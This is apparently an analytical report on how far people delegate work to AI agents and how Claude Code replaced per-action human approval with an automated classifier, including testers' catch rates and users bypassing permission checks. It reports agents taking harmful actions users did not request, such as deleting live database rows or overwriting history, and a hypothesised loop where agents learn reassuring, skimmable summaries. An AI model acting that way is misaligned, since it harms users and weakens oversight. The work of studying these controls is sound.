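The people in auto mode had chosen it themselves, and those with a lot of well-tested code to ship have the most reason to choose it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, early adopters of AI tools were ahead of other developers by nearly two standard deviations before they adopted the tools. A gap like that could easily account for the 25% figure. The figure may also understate the effect of lighter supervision, because many people outside auto mode had already switched off some approval prompts. It is consistent with lighter supervision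 having a large effect or no effect.

### Research and office work

*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares two products from the AI company Perplexity. Search answers questions with cited sources. Computer is an agent that takes a goal, then browses, writes code and produces documents by itself. Three of the four authors work for Perplexity.

In their model, a task with $s$ steps costs

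$$C = f + m s$$

where $f$ is a fixed cost per task and $m$ is the cost of each step. With Search, $f$ is small, because the user only types a question. Each step is expensive, because the user has to read the answer, decide what to do next and do it. With an agent, the user pays more at the start and the end, to specify the job clearly and to check the result, and much less for each step in between. The agent is the cheaper choice when the number of steps exceeds

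$$s^* = \frac{f_{\text{agent}} - f_{\text{search}}}{m_{\text{search}} - m_{\text{agent}}}$$

Suppose typing a question into Search takes one minute, while briefing an agent and checking its work takes ten. Suppose also that each step of the job takes the user a minute with Search and no time with the agent. The agent then saves time on any job of more than nine steps. If the agent asks for approval at every step and each answer takes 20 seconds, the threshold rises to 13.5 steps. If each approval takes 38.6 seconds, the time Hossain and colleagues measured for prompts with a full log, the threshold is about 25 steps. Once each approval takes a minute, the agent saves no time, however long the job is.

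Yang and colleagues compared 10,000 pairs of sessions, each made up of a Search session and a Computer session that started with almost identical requests. Computer worked by itself for an average of 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for Search. Computer users used fewer of their follow-up messages to tell it what to do next and more to check or extend its work.

The researchers estimate that the average task would take a person 269 minutes with Search alone and takes 36 minutes with Computer. They put the savings at 87% in time and 94% in cost. Search accounts for only about half a minute of the 269, so nearly all of that figure is an estimate of human working time. The researchers varied this estimate to see how much it affected the results, which they also checked using user interviews and a separate procedure that used a language model.

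The researchers calculate that a professional with Search would have to complete all the manual steps in under 20 minutes to match Computer's cost. Computer would therefore still be cheaper, though no longer faster, even if the true human time were only a tenth of their estimate, or about 27 minutes.

The paired sessions may not have been the same job. Someone who types a request into Search may want a quick answer, not to spend four hours turning it into a report, so the 269 minutes may include work that nobody would otherwise have done. Computer also has tools that Search lacks, so even a perfect estimate of the time saved would not show how much of it comes from leaving Computer unsupervised.

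Users also gave Computer new kinds of work. In 23% of requests to Computer, at least one detailed task never appeared in the same users' Search requests. Comparing completion times can't put a value on such work, because the person might not have attempted it without the agent.

### METR's randomised trials

Assigning AI at random would remove the bias that arises when people choose for themselves whether to use it. METR (2026) has tried this twice with experienced open-source developers, who listed their tasks in advance and then learned, task by task, whether they could use AI. In the first trial, with tools from early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). In the second, which began in August 2025, ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (38% less to 9% more), and 47 new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Neither of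 the second trial's results rules out no effect.

METR considers the second trial an unreliable guide because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It believes developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much faster.

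Some developers found it hard to say how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while the agent ran. This makes the benefit of unsupervised work particularly hard to measure. If an agent spends an hour on one task while its user finishes another, a timer on the first task may show an hour even if the user gave it only ten minutes of attention. Comparing output over a week would measure the benefit better than timing single tasks.

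Both trials compared work with AI to work without it. Participants in both received no instructions on how closely to supervise their agents, so even a precise result would not have shown the value of autonomy.

### What human steering adds

Removing people from the process would also remove their useful contributions. Cursor published June 2026 figures for its cloud agents, which run on remote machines. About a third of single-turn conversations (one user message and the agent's response) led to a pull request, compared with more than four in five conversations of 12 or more turns. Of those pull requests, 67% from the shortest conversations and 59% from the longest were merged. Multiplying the two rates gives a merged pull request in about 22% of the shortest conversations and nearly half of the longest.

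However, short conversations produced more merged pull requests per message. At these rates, twelve one-message conversations would produce about 2.7 merged pull requests, while one twelve-message conversation would produce about half of one. The longer conversations may have involved larger jobs, which would narrow the gap. Cursor's figures don't show that an extra message causes a job to succeed, because some of the short conversations may have been simple questions that never needed a pull request, and people are more likely to keep talking to an agent that is making progress.

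Agents seem to succeed more often when the user knows the task well. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in the task, so an accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert when asking for an accounting script. By the strictest measure of success, which required evidence such as passing tests, novices succeeded in 15% of sessions and users rated intermediate or higher in 28% to 33%.

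In sessions with errors, failed tests or a frustrated user, 4% of novices still reached verified success, compared with 15% of experts. Novices gave up on 19% of these sessions without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

These comparisons adjust for the kind of task, its estimated value, the month and whether the user worked in software. The expertise ratings are still somewhat circular, because they depend partly on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that went badly for other reasons could make its user look like a novice. The analysis also leaves out non-interactive use, where people supervise least.

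Claude took about 12 actions per instruction from an expert and about five per instruction from a novice. Across all users, people made around 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Schulz reports a similar pattern in Sarkar's study, where more experienced developers were more likely to plan before generating code and accepted agents' edits more often. People appear to add most by choosing the goal and recognising a bad result. If so, a company could stop requiring approval for many individual steps and lose little, provided someone who understands the job sets it up and checks the outcome.

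### An experiment that varies only supervision

None of these studies holds the model fixed and changes only the amount of supervision. Hossain and colleagues varied the approval prompt while keeping the agent's proposed actions the same, but they measured how well people judged the requests, and there was no finished work to count.

A better experiment would give software teams the same model version, tools and spending cap, and change only the approval settings. Each team would spend a few weeks approving every action, another few weeks approving only risky ones, and a third period letting the agent work in an isolated copy of the code and reviewing each finished pull request. The order would be random. Comparing each team with itself would keep differences between people who like autonomy and people who don't from skewing the results.

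Whole teams should change settings together, because one developer's extra pull requests add to a colleague's reviewing. The main outcome would be the amount of work still in use three months later, divided by all the human hours spent on it, including reviewing. The researchers would also record any damage the agents did, and plant known defects to see how many got through under each setting. They should analyse each team by its assigned setting, even if some members turned the prompts off, because self-selection would otherwise bias the comparison again.

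The number of teams needed depends on how much output varies from one period to the next. If it typically varies by 30%, detecting a 25% difference between two settings would take about 23 teams, and detecting a 10% difference would take about 140 (at 5% significance and 80% power). A large software company could run the smaller trial by itself. METR's experience suggests that some developers would resist the strictest setting, so the periods would need to be short or the pay generous.

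Anthropic may already have the data for a rougher test. On August 14, 2026, it made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans, including Team, but left it optional for Enterprise customers for the time being. Users did not choose the date, and the change affected who approved the agent's actions but not the model. Comparing how output changed at Team and Enterprise customers over the following weeks would remove much of the self-selection behind the 25% figure. However, output at large and small customers may have been changing at different rates anyway. Anyone who had set their own default also kept it, so the test would probably understate the effect on people who switched.

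## Are users moving from assisted to delegated work?

Delegated work can grow because people hand over longer tasks, because more people use agents, or because people supervise their agents less. A developer who used to ask an agent to fix one file of payment code might now ask it to update the whole library, while still approving every command. The task is longer, but the supervision hasn't changed. Similarly, a company that gives agents to its sales staff adds users without necessarily reducing supervision. Headlines about agents tend not to distinguish between these changes. Most of the data comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell the agents and measure different things.

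### Longer tasks

Anthropic found that the longest turns in Claude Code, meaning its uninterrupted stretches of work, nearly doubled in length between early autumn 2025 and early January 2026. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable, so the increase applies to roughly one turn in a hundred at most.

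The longest turns then became somewhat shorter from mid-January. Anthropic suggests two possible reasons. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, which may have changed the mix of users, and people may have returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. If hobby projects explain part of the fall, they probably also explain part of the earlier rise, because the peak came just after the holidays.

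Running time is also only a rough measure of a task's size, because a faster model or an agent that splits the work among several parallel subagents can finish the same task sooner.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measures this more directly, by studying how people use OpenAI's Codex. All six authors work for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors. They had a model read a sample of requests from individual accounts and estimate how long each task would take an experienced person without AI. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of active users who sent at least one request estimated to take an hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2%. For tasks of eight hours or more, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

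Someone who sends more requests is more likely to include a long one, so these shares could rise even if the typical task stayed the same. If every request has the same chance $p$ of being long, the share of users who send at least one long request among $n$ is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Each user would have to send about 2.8 times as many requests as before for volume alone to explain the one-hour figures, and about 14 times as many to explain the eight-hour figures. No single increase fits both, so the tasks themselves probably got longer. However, the formula treats all users as alike, and the sample covers only 0.1% of individual users, drawn from those who let OpenAI train on their data. The estimates also describe what people asked for, whether or not Codex managed to do it.

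The first request in a Codex conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an hour of human work. Johnston and colleagues take this to mean that users delegate the broad job first and then ask for narrower refinements.

Very long stretches of agent work are concentrated among a few heavy users. On June 11, 2026, the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours in total. Employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, which requires several agents running at once. Outside OpenAI, the median user still ran Codex only occasionally. Daily running time at the 99th percentile there grew by about 25% in organisations and 50% among individuals over the period studied.

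### More users

The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, 2026. OpenAI opened Codex to free accounts and launched desktop apps while usage was growing, so some of the growth reflects wider access. Johnston and colleagues compared Codex with ChatGPT in three groups to see whether people were replacing chat with an agent.

| Measure, June 2026 | Individual accounts | Organisations | OpenAI staff |
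|---|---|---|---|
| Active users of either product who used Codex | Under 1% | 17.3% | Almost all |
| Codex's share of output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |

The shift looks much broader in the second row than in the first because agents produce a lot of text as they write code and run commands, and the people who adopt them use them heavily. If nine engineers each generate 1,000 tokens in ChatGPT and one other generates 81,000 in Codex, Codex accounts for 90% of the ten engineers' tokens, even though only one of them used it.

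At the companies where OpenAI knew people's job titles, most employees still worked with a chatbot, while a minority delegated a lot of work to Codex. Codex produced 88.3% of engineers' total tokens, but only 26.8% of the average engineer's. Among legal staff, the shares were 17.6% and 1.9%.

People who use Codex aren't always delegating. In the week before June 11, 60.3% of Codex turns used at least one tool. In the other turns, about 40%, Codex only wrote a reply. In ChatGPT, 21.9% of turns used a tool. Some of these tool calls were a single web search, so tool use only roughly separates agents from chat.

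In January 2026, OpenAI's legal and recruiting employees hardly used Codex. By early April it produced about 20% of their tokens, and within another month about 75%. The company was running training sessions at the time, and it doesn't limit how much staff use AI. Johnston and colleagues say OpenAI isn't representative of other organisations, but they think it shows what happens when there are few barriers to adoption.

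Other AI companies also report heavy delegation among their own staff. Cursor said in February 2026 that cloud agents had created more than 30% of the pull requests it merged internally. That figure doesn't show how long the agents' jobs were or how carefully anyone read the changes.

According to Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*, Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. Leading a task means carrying it out from start to finish under human supervision, so the figures measure delegated but not unsupervised work. Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks. In Anthropic's August 2025 staff survey, employees said they used Claude in 60% of their work, and most said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of it. The survey and the 2026 figures don't form a trend, because the survey recorded employees'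 impressions and the later figures come from rated tasks.

### Automation and augmentation on Claude.ai

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, is the longest record of how people divide work with an AI model. Claude sorts each sampled conversation into one of five patterns, which Anthropic groups into two categories.

Automation covers conversations in which the user leaves the task to Claude. In a *directive* conversation, the user gives an instruction, such as "translate this document", and gets a result with little back-and-forth. In a *feedback loop*, the user asks for a result and then sends it back for changes, for example by asking Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual.

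Augmentation covers conversations in which Claude supports the user's own work. The user may refine something with Claude (*task iteration*), ask for an explanation (*learning*), or ask for feedback on their work (*validation*). A developer who writes the code to convert the shop's prices to cents and asks Claude to check it is augmenting, while one who tells Claude to do the conversion is automating.

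| Claude.ai data from | Automation | Augmentation | Directive conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 56% | 27% |
| August 2025 | About 49% | About 47% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | 32% |
| February 2026 | – | 53% | – |

The two August totals come from subtracting the changes Anthropic reported for November. The last row is from PPC Land, a marketing news site. A few per cent of conversations fit neither heading.

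In the August data, published in the September edition (Anthropic, 2025), automation overtook augmentation for the first time, which looked like a move towards delegation. By November the order had reversed. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) suggested that new features, including file creation and memory that lasts between conversations, had encouraged people to work more collaboratively. Anthropic still considered the underlying trend to be towards automation, because automation's share was higher in November than in January 2025. The rise was four percentage points over ten months, with a larger swing in between, so it is weak evidence of lasting change.

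The automation share of Claude.ai conversations fell four points between August and November 2025, and probably only part of that fall came from delegated coding moving to Claude Code. The fall occurred across many occupations. Coding and mathematical tasks also shrank from 40% of Claude.ai conversations in March to 34% in November, but even if coding conversations were 20 percentage points more automated than the rest, losing those six points would lower the automation share by only 1.2 points. Migration would explain more of the fall if the most fully delegated coding work left first.

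Businesses that build Claude into their own software through its API use it mostly for automation. However, Anthropic (2026) reported in *Learning curves* that automation in this traffic had "decreased sharply" by February 2026. Claude Code had by then become a large part of the API sample, and it splits a coding job into many small requests that Anthropic's system labels separately. PPC Land attributes the fall to this change in how workflows are classified. A request from the middle of an agent's run may well look like back-and-forth with a person even if nobody is watching, so the fall doesn't establish that businesses were delegating less work to Claude.

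Automation is also different from autonomy. In the same February data, Anthropic's separate autonomy rating for Claude.ai rose slightly while the share of augmentation increased. Both can rise together because someone who revises a slide deck with Claude ten times may still leave most of the design decisions to it each time.

The June 2026 edition is harder to compare with earlier ones because Anthropic replaced its seven-day samples with continuous sampling and grouped ordinary chat with Cowork, its agent for office work. A difference could come from the method, the added product or a change in users' behaviour. Anthropic gave no new overall split between automation and augmentation in the text, and its public dashboard lists June 26 as its latest update.

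The June edition adds a comparison between products. Claude rated how much it was left to decide in each conversation, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. About two thirds of this gap arose because people delegated more in Claude Code when producing the same kind of output, and the rest because they produced different kinds of output there.

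For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one took a single human prompt. Claude Code users choose Anthropic's most capable models more often, but among conversations that used Sonnet, a mid-range model, Claude Code's autonomy rating was still 0.26 points higher.

People who choose Claude Code may already want to delegate, so the product didn't necessarily cause the difference. Either way, people who switch from chat to Claude Code could raise the total amount of delegated work without changing the Claude.ai series much, so that series can't show whether Anthropic's customers as a whole are delegating more.

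### Less supervision

Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions one by one. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Anthropic interprets this as a gradual build-up of trust, but notes that manual approval was the default, so some users may just have been changing the setting to suit their preferences.

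The comparison is between users with different levels of experience, not between dates. People who dislike working with an agent are unlikely to reach 750 sessions, so the users who do may have been more willing to trust it from the start. If new users arrive fast enough, the overall rate of auto-approval can also stay flat or fall while each user auto-approves more often.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to beginners checking each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the rate would probably rise even if nobody watched more closely, because users can redirect an agent when it stops for approval but have to interrupt one that keeps going.

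Users also interrupt for different reasons. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrected Claude, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user had enough help to carry on alone. The interruption rate therefore doesn't measure how many errors users caught, or how many they missed while looking elsewhere.

In Anthropic's data on Claude.ai, people who had signed up at least six months earlier gave fewer directive instructions and went back and forth with Claude more than newer users did. They also brought it harder tasks. Experience seems to make people more selective about what they hand over in chat, though it makes them less inclined to approve each step in Claude Code.

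On Anthropic's API, some human involvement was apparent in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are probably too high because Claude tends to overestimate human involvement. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Supervision can therefore fall as tasks get longer, even if no one has decided to trust the agent more.

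Claude partly makes up for this by stopping on its own to ask questions. In Claude Code, it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it asked questions more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be asking at the right moments.

Running several agents at once also limits how closely a person can follow any of them. In the week OpenAI measured, about two thirds of outside Codex users never had two agents running at once for more than 30 seconds. Among OpenAI's own staff, 28.6% had five or more running at some point. Nobody can read the output of five agents as it appears, so these employees must have been checking selectively or afterwards. The outside users who ran one agent at a time could follow its work, but the data can't show whether they did.

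Anthropic's staff have run into the same limit. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, interactive agents, which employees direct themselves, worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Reading everything their agents wrote would take even non-technical staff half the working week, so few people can be reading it all.

Yet agents in the study spent about 80% of session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* and Hale's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* (2026). If the six-to-one ratio includes that time, the agents were actively working for only about 1.2 hours per employee hour. Hochstein's *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026) observes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.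 Idle time matters little if the person is doing something more useful than responding to the agent.

Some supervision has changed form. The share of interactive sessions spent on "meta-work", such as setting up, directing and monitoring AI systems, rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to Business Today. An employee who builds a dashboard to track ten agents is still supervising them, but approval and interruption rates would not measure that work.

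A person can also catch mistakes after the run by reviewing an agent's pull request before it is merged. Such reviews became less common at the company He and colleagues studied, although their figures include changes by both people and agents. Review counts from public GitHub projects are harder to interpret. Someone who works alone may read an agent's changes carefully and merge them without leaving a review, and someone else may click "approve" without reading anything, so the counts can understate or overstate human checking.

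Records of whole sessions give a closer view of how much users delegate. Johnston and colleagues cite SWE-chat, a collection of real coding-agent sessions from open-source developers. These users had the agent write code but still directed the work, often correcting the agent as they went.

### Could models handle more autonomy than they get?

Anthropic concludes from its study of Claude Code that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". If this is right, the main limits on delegation are habits, settings and product design, and companies are missing out on work that current models could do.

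One argument against better models as the cause of longer turns is that the longest turns grew smoothly, whereas Anthropic would expect a jump at each release. But people may take weeks to discover that a new model can manage a bigger job, which would turn a sudden gain in capability into a gradual rise in turn length. A better model may also finish each job faster, so people could delegate larger tasks after a release while turns stayed about as long as before.

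Anthropic also reports that, among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the most challenging tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This suggests that people could intervene less without getting worse results. But the models improved over the same months, so staff may have been giving Claude more freedom at about the rate it became able to use it. The figures therefore don't suggest that autonomy lagged behind capability.

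The third comparison is with METR's tests, in which Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures aren't directly comparable, since METR's is the time a human would need. An agent working ten times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in 30 minutes, which would eliminate the gap.

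A 50% success rate is also a low standard for leaving an agent alone. Failures in the tests had no real-world consequences, but a failed update to a live shop can cost more than supervising the agent would have. Many turns are short because the user asked for something small, such as an explanation of what a function does, that doesn't need a 40-minute run.

Differences between groups using the same technology are better evidence for the overhang. Johnston and colleagues argue that if adoption depended only on what the model could do, people would use Codex in similar ways wherever it was available. Instead, OpenAI's staff delegate far more than its customers do. The legal and recruiting teams went from 20% to 75% in a month, which is probably too fast for better models to be the main reason. Anthropic also found that people delegate more in Claude Code than in chat, even with the same class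 of model.

These comparisons make it likely that many people could delegate more than they do. They don't show how much of the extra work would be good enough to use. OpenAI measured tokens, running time and the size of requests, and Anthropic's autonomy ratings describe how much Claude was left to decide. To measure the overhang, researchers would have to rerun jobs that people had supervised closely, this time without supervision in an isolated copy of the original environment, and count how many results the same people would accept.

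## What happened to step-by-step approval in coding agents?

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before each file write and each shell command, a typed instruction that might run the tests or delete a folder. Users approved almost everything, and many found ways to stop the requests. Since August 2026, an automated check has made these decisions in most new sessions. Anthropic has published data on how users responded to the permission requests and how well the automated check works.

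### From manual approval to auto mode

Claude Code became generally available in May 2025, according to Anthropic's *Release Notes*. Users who disliked the approval prompts could run commands in a sandbox, which restricts the files and networks those commands can reach, or turn off all permission checks. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced another option for people who wanted to start a large task and leave it running. Help Net Security reported that auto mode was at first a preview that an administrator had to enable.

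| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| March 24 | Auto mode launches as an optional preview on the Team plan |
| July 10 | All Claude Code users can choose it |
| August 14 | It becomes the default for new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans |
| September 25 | It becomes the default for interactive sessions through outside cloud providers |
| September 28 | It becomes the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider |
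| October 22 | Anthropic announces the same default for most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans |

The July date comes from a note Anthropic added to its launch post, and Hall reported in *PSA* (2026) that the August change had taken effect.

Enterprise and API customers kept manual approval as their starting mode for about six weeks longer than other users. Anthropic said the delay gave administrators time to review auto mode. Its documentation page *Choose a permission mode* still listed manual approval as the starting mode for these customers on September 23. Anthropic switched them to auto mode on September 28, according to its list of product changes. It had already stopped charging them for the computing that the check uses.

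The documentation from November lists few exceptions. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, still start in manual mode. Unattended runs do too, and any action that needs approval in them fails unless someone has approved it in advance. In late September, Anthropic let some unattended runs start in auto mode, but it later reversed the change. Administrators can block auto mode, and users can return to manual approval with a keystroke.

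The safety data Anthropic published with the August change applies only to Claude Code, so there is less public evidence for extending auto mode to other apps. Mistakes in those apps, such as a mistaken email that a customer has already read, may also be harder to undo than a change to a file, which a developer can restore to its old version.

### What the automated check examines

When the agent requests an action in auto mode, Claude Code first applies any rules that the user or organisation has written. File reads and edits inside the project then mostly go ahead without further checks. Most other actions go to a second AI model, the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. If it blocks an action, the agent tries another way to do the job. After three blocks in a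 row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

In the payment-library job, the agent could edit the shop's code and run the tests without asking. By default, the classifier would stop the agent from putting the new version live. But it wouldn't examine an edit that charges 20 cents instead of $20, because that edit is inside the project. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that developers can review such edits later. Auto mode replaces the approval prompt as a guard against dangerous actions, but leaves ordinary mistakes to whoever reviews the finished work.

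Besides removing approval prompts, auto mode encourages Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions. Those questions had partly made up for lighter supervision on difficult tasks.

Anthropic has both tightened and loosened the check since March. The default list of blocked actions has grown from just over 20 rules to more than 40 entries, although a rule and an entry may not be the same unit. In March, the rules blocked agents from pushing changes directly to a project's main branch. By November, they allowed this unless the project had its own protection against it. Anthropic also recommended isolated environments for auto mode in March, but wrote in its September documentation that auto mode doesn't need isolation, though a sandbox adds protection.

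### How users had weakened the limit

By August 2026, users were approving 97% of permission prompts, compared with the 93% Anthropic reported in March. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless, because if one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of commands.

Users' settings are stronger evidence. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. As of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt. Such a rule can be narrow, for example allowing only the tests to run, but Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. Allowing any Python program is nearly as permissive as allowing any command, because the program can itself delete files or send data elsewhere.

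The share of users with a standing rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. At that rate, it would have passed 55% by the time the default changed. In all, 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. Step-by-step approval had therefore become a much weaker limit on agents before Anthropic changed the default, which fits the earlier finding that experienced users auto-approve more often.

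Claude Code can propose a plan before it edits anything, and users rejected 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Some of this gap exists because the two decisions are different. A user may reject a plan just because they want a different design, and people who ask for a plan have chosen to review one. But the gap suggests that people pay attention when their answer affects how the work is done, and that many small requests are a poor way to get that attention.

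Auto mode is looser than before for users who read every prompt carefully, but stricter for some others. It suspends the broadest standing rules, so the classifier now checks commands that used to run unchecked.

The new default does least for users who had already made bypass mode their own default, which removed the most protection. They are invited once to switch, and if they decline, bypass mode remains their default.

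### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To compare the check with human reviewers, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on code in a test environment, and partway through each session the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Approving the command did no harm because only the text of the prompt had changed.

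The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, so we can calculate how often both, only the testers, only auto mode, or neither stopped a command.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

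Using both safeguards together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than the automated check alone. The human testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked and about 5% of those it missed. They were a poor backup for the check in this test, though the 5% figure is based on only six refusals.

People also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but the vendor doesn't say in the announcement whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to see the command late, which would explain part of the decline.

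The setting could have lowered the human catch rate. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and a mistake would have had no consequences for them. A developer who could lose a week's work might read more carefully, or even less carefully after months of harmless prompts. People caught far more in the study by Hossain and colleagues, where reviewing was their only task, so the 13.6% figure shouldn't be treated as a fixed limit on human attention.

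The test may also have made the automated check look better than it is in practice, because real mistakes are often less clear. In March, Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. Auto mode missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history.

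An attentive user has an advantage in these cases because they know what they meant by the request. Some of the 52 actions were in the sample because an Anthropic employee had refused them. The classifier now runs on a newer model, but the August announcement gives no new miss rate for this kind of action.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it promotes auto mode partly as a way to leave models running for hours. It chose to compare auto mode with "an average user clicking through prompts", which is an easier standard to beat than careful review. Even so, minor flaws in the study could not explain a gap of 75 percentage points. An independent team could repeat the experiment with developers working on their own code.

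### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how serious each harmful action was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

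These sessions avoid the artificial setting but bring back self-selection, because users chose their own mode. Anthropic's documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work, where a mistake can do more damage. The data covers only flagged sessions, so it can't establish the claim in Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) that harmful actions were over twice as likely under manual approval. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the overall rates of harm would be about equal.

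The automated check seems to interrupt harmless work much less often. The March version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from Anthropic's own staff. If a person had to approve every action, a job of 60 actions would stop 60 times. With the automated check, there would be about one wrong block for every four such jobs, and the agent can usually find another way around it.

### Objections to relying on the check

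The programmer Simon Willison responded on his blog the day after the August announcement. He agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. He worries more about malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads than about accidental damage, and he doubts that auto mode can stop every such attack.

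Willison would rather limit what agents can reach, so that a bad decision can't do much harm. This scope limit doesn't depend on anyone recognising a dangerous action. Anthropic objects that sandboxes take more work to maintain, because somebody has to configure each new capability, and that a task that needs network access breaks the isolation. A company that took Willison's advice would spend less time on approval prompts but more on setup.

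How much the 11% of dangerous actions that auto mode misses matters depends partly on how many more actions the agents take. In the experiment, people missed 86.4% of the dangerous commands, so agents in auto mode would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous actions before more got through than under human review. If a careful reviewer catches half of the dangerous actions and auto mode misses 17%, the agents would have to attempt only about three times as many. Longer runs make such an increase possible. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, one customer describes an agent that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m.

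In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that, over time, "oversight degrades the overseer". People who approve a stream of routine actions stop paying attention, and because the agent does the work, they get less practice at the skills they need to judge it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

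Mitchell and her co-authors add that developers can make the problem worse by training on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training may teach agents to write reassuring summaries that are easy to skim. They present this feedback loop as a possibility and don't show that it has happened.

The argument applies to both the old prompts and auto mode. Constant prompts tire people out, but without them people get less practice and know less about what the agent is doing. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Claude Code also returns to manual approval after repeated blocks, so someone could have to judge a risky action after hours away from the job.

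*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation, self-reports, and studies of people writing or making decisions with AI. Anthropic's experiment supports the paper's claim about fatigue, since participants caught less as a single session went on. But it can't show a loss of skill, which would develop over months and remain after a rest.

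Mitchell and her co-authors suggest reserving approval for decisions that need human judgement and letting people review related actions as a batch, rather than returning to constant prompts. Companies could also plant known errors to check whether reviewers are still paying attention, give reviewers breaks, and have them regularly do the work without AI. All of these measures take working time, which would offset some of what companies gain from agents.

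### Was approval replaced or abandoned?

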